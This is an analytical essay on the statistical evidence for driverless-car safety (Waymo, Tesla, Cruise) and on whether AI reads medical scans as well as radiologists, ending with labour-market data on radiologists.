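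It takes much longer to show that cars are somewhat safer than people. Kalra and Paddock use this formula for the number of miles, n:

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the cars' true rate. The number 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test will detect a real improvement. If the cars are 20% safer than people, n is about 11 billion miles. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, a smaller improvement takes far more miles to prove, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

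The requirements are lower for injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
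| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before selling their cars. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But the public would then already be sharing the road with 10,000 cars whose safety nobody had proved.

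One reply is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, argued that crashes might be the better measure, since seat belts and airbags will protect people in driverless cars too. About a million crash-free miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

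Crash counts are also a good measure of safety only if a driverless car's crashes kill people about as often as a human driver's, which is doubtful because the crashes are of different kinds. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared 828 crashes of cars with automated driving systems (ADS) with a national sample of crashes recorded by police. The share of driverless cars' crashes that involved only one vehicle was at most about half the human share, and so was the share in which one vehicle turned across another's path. Fewer of these crashes may well mean fewer deaths, but software could also have a rare and deadly fault that a count of minor crashes would miss.

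Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and other tests alongside road driving. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat fatal human mistakes, but because a human mistake started every crash in the test, it is poor evidence about mistakes that only software makes.

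The enormous mileages also depend on assuming that driverless cars are only slightly safer than people. The same formula gives about 1.1 billion miles for cars that halve the death rate. For cars that cut it by 80%, the expected deaths are too few for the formula to be reliable, but an exact calculation shows that 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of demonstrating that the cars are safer than human drivers.

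### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At their usual pace, they would have passed 275 million in early July, ten years after the RAND report. But some crashes during those miles were fatal. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the others.

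Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, using police records and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and counts every crash, whoever caused it.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
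| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The gap is widest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with injuries and human drivers would have had 404. It is narrowest for rear-end collisions, at 88 against 169.

These figures come from Waymo, which profits from them, so the assumptions behind them need checking. Waymo raises the injury crash figure for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag figures also show an 82% reduction, with no such adjustment, so the result doesn't depend on it.

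The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. Companies must report even tiny scrapes to the federal regulator, but people often don't report them to anyone. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and considered whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

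That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos about 40% less often, but the sample was too small to rule out no difference.

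The size of the advantage varies by city and by benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but that was based on two Waymo crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, whereas Waymo weights its figure towards the busy districts where its cars work and adds unreported crashes. Both comparisons show large reductions in injury crashes in the city, of 90% and 76%. It is hard to construct a reasonable benchmark that makes Waymo's cars look worse than average drivers, but the 82% figure is imprecise.

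Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. About half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of driverless cars' crashes and 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless cars had passengers, the figure was 44%. By that calculation, empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between 28% and 66%. They can't explain why there were fewer crashes, or why airbags opened less often, since a Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard.

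Another weakness is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify them and compared the results with the points of contact recorded on the same forms. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. People who read the same descriptions may also have underestimated how often the automated car hit the other vehicle. The total number of crashes is harder to distort in this way.

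An average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis might prefer to compare them with taxi drivers. A report from Impact NYC compared Waymo's cars with New York's for-hire fleet and found that Waymo's had fewer injury crashes but a higher rate of crashes with serious injury or death. The newsletter writer Andrew Miller rejects the finding as wrong. Waymo says that no public data on crashes and mileage would allow such a comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

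There is still too little evidence to tell whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Koopman told The New Republic that Waymo needs a billion miles before anyone can tell, and Waymo agrees that it has too few for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found that the human drivers in their study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean about six in Waymo's 271.3 million. Waymo counted three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. Drivers no safer than average would have a 15% chance of being in three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance, so Waymo's lower number could be due to luck.

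### Tesla's crash rate

Tesla's robotaxis have a much shorter record, and less of it is public. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. It put the average American's rate at one crash every 500,000 miles and concluded that Tesla's cars crashed about eight times as often as human drivers.

That comparison is unfair to Tesla in two ways. The 14 crashes include bumps that a private driver would never report, and the 500,000-mile figure counts a two-car collision as one crash, although two drivers were involved. If each vehicle is counted separately, as Waymo explains in its notes on method, Americans have a police-recorded crash about every 300,000 miles.

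If 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report to the police, the share that Teoh and colleagues found across the industry, Tesla had about three such crashes in 800,000 miles, or one every 260,000 miles. That is close to the human rate in Austin of one every 287,000 miles. But with only three crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from one per 91,000 miles to one per 1.3 million. Nearly all of the cars had an employee aboard, who presumably prevented some crashes.

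Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids the problem of which crashes people report. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes of any size on public roads in the roughly 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, or one every 134,000 miles. Tesla's cars crashed roughly twice as often. The real difference may be larger, because the federal regulator stopped requiring reports of crashes with only the most trivial damage a few days before Tesla's service opened.

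In July 2026 Tesla said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without an employee aboard and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable incidents" include every crash that a person would report to the police, average human drivers in Austin would have a 27% chance of driving that far without one. The record was encouraging but too short to show that the cars were safer than human drivers.

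Tesla's Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that only four happened in driverless service, all at about 8 kilometres an hour (5 mph) or less. The two crashes with injuries happened during faster tests with a driver aboard. More worryingly, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, finds that robotaxi crashes rose faster than miles driven in the latest federal data.

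Over the 3.3 million driverless miles that Tesla's cars had covered by October, human drivers in Austin would be expected to have 11 or 12 crashes that they would report to the police. A careful count of Tesla's crashes could therefore now show whether its cars are much better or much worse than people. The distance is still too short to compare serious-injury crashes, because human drivers would be expected to have less than one. An outside researcher would also need reliable mileage data, which companies don't have to publish. Only Waymo provided it when Teoh and colleagues did their study, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is still no standard way to compare the companies' safety claims.

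### Accidents, recalls and permits

Regulators have mostly reacted to single events, which are weak evidence of a car's average safety. The most consequential was the Cruise accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but still hit her. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a side impact. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), and she was seriously injured.

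California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. State officials said Cruise had at first shown them only video from before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere, and soon recalled 950 cars to change their software. It later admitted sending federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

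Teoh and colleagues name one other crash that was enough to end a company's driverless programme. In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They note that such crashes may not reflect how the cars usually perform. But a company that can lose billions of dollars over one crash has good reason to expand slowly, even if its average record is excellent.

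Crash statistics miss some harms, since a driverless car that delays an ambulance can cause a death without being in a crash. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. That month a state commission nevertheless allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout the city. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state told Cruise to halve its fleet. Federal officials were still pressing the industry about blocked ambulances in 2026.

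Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard a fault can be to remove. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus extends its stop sign to let children off. In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district recorded Waymos driving past stopped buses about 20 times, and a similar case in Atlanta led to a federal investigation. Waymo updated its software in November and recalled more than 3,000 cars in December. A recall of driverless cars can mean only new software, sent to the whole fleet without a visit to a garage. But the district reported more cases after the update, and in April 2026 Streetsblog NYC reported that Waymos were still passing buses in both cities.

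A software fault that makes a car ignore a stopped school bus may affect every car in the fleet, in any city, while a human driver's mistake is limited to that driver. This fault did not show up in the cars' excellent average record because stopped school buses are rare and ignoring one does not always cause a crash.

Waymo's pause in freeway driving in May 2026 and California's ban in November involve a different gap in the evidence. The 271.3 million miles in Waymo's crash comparison cover only surface streets, so they provide almost no evidence about safety on freeways, where cars travel much faster and a stopped vehicle is more dangerous. A company that moves to a new type of road has to start collecting evidence again.

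States differ in what they require before a company can put self-driving cars on the road. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and serving the public, and a company needs further permission to charge for rides. In Texas, under rules that took effect in 2026, a company gets permission by certifying for itself that, among other things, its cars can obey traffic laws, record data and come to a safe stop if the system fails. It does not have to demonstrate a particular crash rate. The difference probably helps explain why Tesla's service is driverless in Texas but not in California.

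Neither state has demanded the proof that Kalra and Paddock described. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, and Teoh and colleagues report that it drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix that year, less than 0.03% of the 275 million that proof would require. The difficulty of proving safety therefore can't explain why the first services arrived late, but it helps explain why they grew slowly afterwards. A company that has driven 74,000 miles without a serious crash can rule out only rates worse than about one per 25,000 miles, and even that rate would be intolerable in a fleet of thousands of cars.

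### Which delays a more capable model would have shortened

A model with a broader understanding of the world would have helped most in rare situations. It could have recognized a flood or a closed lane and predicted the consequences without needing many examples of each. It might also have inferred that a person was under the Cruise car. Fewer such failures would have let companies remove their safety drivers sooner, so a far better model in 2016 might have saved years.

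Understanding alone would not have made self-driving cars reliable enough, as the school buses show. The rule is simple, and Waymo's cars obviously don't ignore every bus, but they have to follow the rule every time, including when the bus is half hidden or its sign is only starting to move. A car also has only a fraction of a second to react and a limited computer, so its makers can't just install the largest model available.

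Better models can either shorten or lengthen the time needed to prove safety. Large improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate than small ones, as the fall from 11 billion miles to 580 million shows. But with every new model, it becomes less clear whether the old miles still count. Waymo combines the results of all its software versions, because splitting them up would leave too few miles for each. If it replaced its driving model every three months, each version would cover about 50 million miles, which is plenty for comparing injury crashes but less than a fifth of what is needed to assess the risk of deaths, even if no one died. Faster progress in AI could therefore give regulators weaker evidence about each version, even as the cars improve. More realistic simulators, which AI can help to build, are the most likely solution.

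A better model would not have stopped Cruise's staff from making a false report. It also would not have changed the number of permits California requires, although a car with fewer faults would have given officials fewer reasons to suspend permits.

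## Can AI read scans better than radiologists?

Software that reads medical scans is much easier to test than a driverless car. Hospitals keep millions of old scans, often with records of what the patients turned out to have, so researchers can test a program on thousands of them in a day without endangering anyone. A large archive also already contains many rare cases, whereas a fleet of cars may need years to encounter enough rare events. The best-known forecast about radiology still had not come true by its first deadline.

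### Hinton's forecast and his correction

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted at a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence that AI would soon outperform radiologists. A young doctor later quoted him in The New Republic as saying that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". Hinton added that it might take ten, and he advised people to stop training radiologists immediately. According to a forum post titled *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, his reason was that a network could get much more experience than a person.

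The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected, though two other leading AI researchers, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were sitting with Hinton. Gans separates Hinton's prediction, which is about what AI can do, from his advice, which assumes AI will replace radiologists.

In May 2025 Hinton told a New York Times reporter by email that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to Stellar Moments, he has since told the BBC that he was off by a factor of two, or perhaps three. That would move the five-year date to between 2026 and 2031.

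The narrower version fits the reason he gave in 2016, because experience with millions of images helps mainly with reading images. But his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if reading images was nearly the whole job, so his audience had good reason to hear a broader claim. The narrower version is still worth testing because it is only about what AI can do.

### How a network learns to read scans

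A neural network receives a scan as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. It uses these numbers to calculate a score between 0 and 1 for each disease. During training, a program compares the score with a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and adjusts the network's settings slightly to bring the score closer to the label. It repeats this for many thousands of scans. Researchers then test the network on scans that were not used in training.

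Suppose a network scores nine chest X-rays for pneumonia. The four patients with pneumonia score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five without it score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the software flags any score above it. At a threshold of 0.5, the software flags three of the four sick patients, so its *sensitivity* is 75%. It clears four of the five healthy ones, so its *specificity* is 80%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises sensitivity to 100% but cuts specificity to 60%.

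The *area under the curve*, or AUC, summarises a network's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The example contains 20 such pairs, and the sick patient scores higher in 17, so the AUC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network gives 1.

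A radiologist who answers yes or no has a single sensitivity and a single specificity, while a network's vary with the threshold for calling a scan positive. Researchers can therefore easily make a network look better than a radiologist on one measure by choosing a threshold that worsens the other.

### CheXNet

A year after Hinton's forecast, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford University, including Andrew Ng, published *CheXNet* (2017). They took a network trained on ImageNet photographs and trained it further on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They then compared how well the network and four Stanford radiologists detected pneumonia in 420 X-rays.

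Nobody had confirmed which of the 420 patients had pneumonia, so the researchers scored each reader by agreement with the other readers. They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although one of the four scored 0.442. Ng tweeted that software could now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists, and asked whether they should worry about their jobs.

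The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner looked through the ChestX-ray14 images and found that many of the labels were wrong. Software had produced the labels by searching written reports for the names of diseases, but a report can mention a disease without diagnosing it. These errors affected CheXNet's training more than its test, because the Stanford radiologists had relabelled the test images.

The comparison with radiologists also had problems. Doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from fever, cough and blood tests, and on an X-ray it can look like several other conditions. The radiologists saw only one frontal image of each patient, without the medical history and side view they normally use. CheXNet had the same limits, but it was built for this task. Scores were low for both CheXNet and the radiologists, which shows how little even the experts agreed. CheXNet was good evidence that a network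 could match radiologists at labelling single images from one collection.

### Why accuracy fell at new hospitals

John Zech and colleagues tested whether such results carry over to other hospitals in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, which had supplied ChestX-ray14, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from these two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

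Part of the cause was *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a clue that correlates with the disease in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could therefore do well by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from, which networks could do more than 99.9% of the time. Scoring every Mount Sinai patient as likely to have pneumonia and everyone else as unlikely gave an AUC of 0.861, but that rule can't distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it in Indiana, because it gives them all the same score.

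A network can also learn to recognize signs of treatment instead of the disease. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020) that a network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.94 when patients had drains and 0.77 when they did not. The network was therefore worse at identifying untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

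Accuracy can also fall without any shortcut. Suppose a new hospital's scanner produces slightly different images, which lower every score in the nine-patient example by a third. The sick patients still outrank the healthy ones in 17 of 20 pairs, so the AUC stays at 0.85. But at the old threshold of 0.5, the software now catches only two of the four patients with pneumonia. The hospital would have to notice the problem and choose a new threshold.

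Newer models that answer questions about images also use shortcuts. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) shows that some can answer questions about an X-ray without relying on it. They may instead use the wording of the question or knowledge of which diseases are common.

For years most tools also covered very little of a radiologist's work. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 1,000 medical AI applications, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most of the radiology tools "look for one thing", the radiologist Charles Kahn told the New York Times in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. Developers at Damo Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, say a single-disease tool usually takes about two years to train. At that pace, one team would need 292 years to cover 146 conditions.

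### Abdominal scans

Damo Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou published RADAR, a model that covers those 146 conditions, in the journal Science on 18 September 2026. It reads CT scans, which combine X-rays from many angles into hundreds of cross-sections. The researchers trained it on more than 400,000 abdominal scans, according to their summary, *RADAR*. The model learned from reports that doctors had already written, so nobody had to mark diseases on the images by hand.

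Earlier models that learned from radiologists' reports had worked badly on abdominal scans. In 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), an enthusiastic Chinese account, one of the developers explains that these models tended to learn shortcuts and miss important abnormalities among healthy tissue. He watched radiologists and saw that they check one organ at a time. RADAR therefore first finds each organ, then matches it with the part of the report that describes it.

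One test compared RADAR with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions on scans of 300 patients. RADAR did better on average than 23 of them, including all 15 junior radiologists, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). The three who beat it were among the 11 senior radiologists.

RADAR also did well at other hospitals. Its mean AUC was 0.913 in internal testing on 39,160 examinations and about 0.895 at eight outside centres, a much smaller drop than Zech and colleagues had found. On 27,267 emergency scans, its mean AUC for 17 urgent conditions was 0.904. The larger, more varied training set and the organ-by-organ design probably helped. However, the outside tests used old scans rather than new patients.

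An AUC near 0.9 can still mean many false alarms when one model checks for so many conditions. If RADAR had a specificity of 90% for every condition, a patient with none of them would get about 15 false alarms on average. Even at 99%, the average would be 1.5. Radiologists can also use the patient's symptoms, history and blood tests to help rule conditions out, and they must notice diseases that are not on RADAR's list. Still, RADAR is the strongest evidence that a single system can read a whole type of scan about as well as specialists.

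Some narrower tools find things that radiologists do not normally look for. Damo's Grape model detects stomach cancer on CT scans taken without the injected dye that makes organs easier to distinguish. It had a sensitivity of 85.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, well ahead of radiologists, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Doctors usually diagnose stomach cancer with a camera passed down the throat rather than from these scans. Detecting it this way is medically valuable because many people have such scans for other reasons, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI can do what radiologists already do.

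### Breast screening

Almost all of these comparisons used stored images, but the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women attending breast screening to be screened with or without AI. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

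The main question was how many women would later have an *interval cancer*, a cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results for 105,915 women.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
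|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% cut in interval cancers that headlines announced could easily be chance. It amounts to about 82 women against 93, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, meaning no more than 20% more interval cancers, and it succeeded.

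The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031). It came mostly from extra cancers found at screening, about 338 compared with 262. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the same 29% increase, along with 44% less reading work. If the number of interval cancers had not changed, the extra detections would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of those cancers might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, so not every extra detection is a benefit. But Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or glands where they began, which reduces that worry.

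The MASAI trial is strong evidence that software can take over much of the second radiologist's work. It cannot show whether software reads mammograms better than radiologists, because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups.

### Chest X-rays

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023) tested whether software could clear normal chest X-rays by itself. The software detected 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, but its threshold was set so low that it also flagged 72% of the normal ones. Radiologists' written reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays. These detection rates alone don't show that the software read X-rays better, because software that flagged every X-ray would detect all the abnormal ones.

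In a much larger British test, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program at five hospital sites for a year without letting it affect patients' care (*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*). The program classed 20% of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 35%.

Experts reviewed the X-rays on which the program and the radiologists' reports disagreed, and found that the program had made 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues give this as 0.05% of all X-rays. The rate was one in 400 among the 12,422 X-rays the program called normal, which matters more to a hospital that would let it clear X-rays without a doctor. That rate may be tolerable, since radiologists also miss things, but the study could not measure their misses because it used their reports as the standard. The researchers recommend using the program to decide which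 X-rays can wait, and do not suggest leaving those unread.

Other programs write a full draft report. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study in which 88.4% of the AI's reports met a standard of acceptability, similar to the share for radiologists' reports, but fewer could be used without revision. The AI's reports were more sensitive to abnormalities that needed follow-up but less specific, and most of the chest radiologists surveyed did not think them reliable enough to replace their own.

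Reports that are acceptable on average can still miss serious problems. In a trial in daily hospital practice, covered in AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, a drafting system detected only 72.7% of unexpected collapsed lungs, though its specificity was 99.9%. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five freely available models on 432 X-rays that showed a collapsed lung. Two models detected none, and wrote fluent explanations that named the signs of a collapsed lung and denied that they were present. Two others detected 38% and 67%. These were small models, well behind the best commercial ones, but a hospital that looked only at average accuracy would not have noticed the failure.

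### Difficult cases

General-purpose chatbots can now also interpret scans, and they have improved quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3% on Japan's radiology board examination, compared with 65% to 83% for newly certified radiologists, according to OwnYourAI's *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*.

Chatbots do less well on cases chosen to be hard. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult images, each with one clear diagnosis, and showed them to four radiologists, four trainees and five chatbots. Graders gave half a point for a partly correct answer. In November 2025 they added a newer model and reported the result in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

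| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Certified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The score of Google's general model rose by 22 percentage points between two versions tested about three months apart. This is consistent with the forecast that general AI progress would improve performance on specific tasks such as reading scans. However, the lead over trainees is only three cases out of 50, and all the readers had to name a diagnosis from an image without patient history.

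A second version of the test, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and asks radiologists and models to rate their confidence in each answer. A confident answer earns full points if it is right and loses as many if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points. The best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro had nearly caught up with the radiologists.

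Most of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from models guessing when they should pass the case to a doctor. Models built specifically for medicine were among the worst at this. Companies have since released newer general models, and if scores have kept rising as fast as they did between the two tests, one of these models may already score as well as the radiologists.

Asking a second chatbot to check the first is not much of a safeguard. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real cases that doctors had picked because they expected pattern matching to fail on them. The best system passed eight, and all seven failed on 11. There were 11 multiple-choice cases, and in nine of them most of the systems chose the same wrong answer. Choosing such hard cases exaggerates how often the systems fail in ordinary use, but the results show that different companies' models tend to fail together.

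### Whether the ten-year forecast held

Hinton's five-year prediction was wrong. In 2021 the available tools mostly looked for one finding each, and developers could not be sure they would be accurate at a new hospital. His ten-year version, which ended in late 2026, came much closer. Software now beats most radiologists in a test of reading abdominal CT scans, finds some cancers on scans where doctors would not normally look for them, and can replace much of the second reading in breast screening. It does not yet match specialists on hard cases across many types of scan when scoring penalizes overconfidence, and its chest X-ray reports still need more correction than theirs.

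The forecast therefore failed if it was a claim about all the images that radiologists interpret, though perhaps by only a year or two. A direct test would have one AI system, working alone, read every scan that a hospital produced over several months, and would check its reports and the radiologists' reports against what later happened to the patients. RADAR falls short of this test because it covers one part of the body, MASAI because it kept a radiologist in every case, and RadLE because it uses selected images.

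Hinton was right that a network can learn from far more scans than a radiologist could ever read. A senior radiologist at the Hangzhou hospital told 新智元 that even an experienced colleague needs 20 to 30 minutes for an abdominal scan. At that speed, reading RADAR's 400,000 training scans would take 67 to 100 years of full-time work. But CheXNet also had more than 100,000 X-rays to learn from, and networks like it still learned to recognize which hospital an image came from, despite training on that scale. Years later, Rajpurkar, who led the work on CheXNet, said in a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that "we're not there yet" on a system that could handle the range of tasks a senior trainee does.

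## Why the demand for radiologists rose

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised against training any more radiologists. US hospitals trained more anyway and still have thousands of vacancies. If they had followed his advice, the country would now have about 5,000 fewer radiologists.

### Jobs, pay and scans since 2016

The number of US radiologists has grown slowly. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, researchers at Yale counted 34,328 in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022. The population also grew, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology, the profession's main US body, reports faster growth of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Training places increased by a third, from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025, but a new trainee needs five or six years to qualify.

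Pay and vacancies are clearer signs of demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites a survey that put radiologists' average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. A recruitment site listed 7,469 jobs in May 2026, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, gives a lower average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that time, so the real increase was about a tenth.

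The number of scans has grown faster than the number of doctors. US radiology case loads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. One reason is that the population is ageing, and older people have at least twice as many scans as everyone else. Another is that emergency doctors order scans to save time and protect themselves from lawsuits, as researchers and radiologists explain in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026).

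Official forecasters expect demand to stay high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. A federal health agency projects that the supply of radiologists will meet 90% of demand in 2038. But its figure for doctors in general is 88%, so a shortage of radiologists is by itself weak evidence about the effect of AI.

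The Neiman Health Policy Institute projects that the number of radiologists will rise from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055, even if training places stop increasing (HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055*). Some radiologists doubted that anyone could forecast their numbers 30 years ahead (Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*). Such projections are based largely on population, ageing and the rate at which doctors leave, so they are poor evidence about what AI will do.

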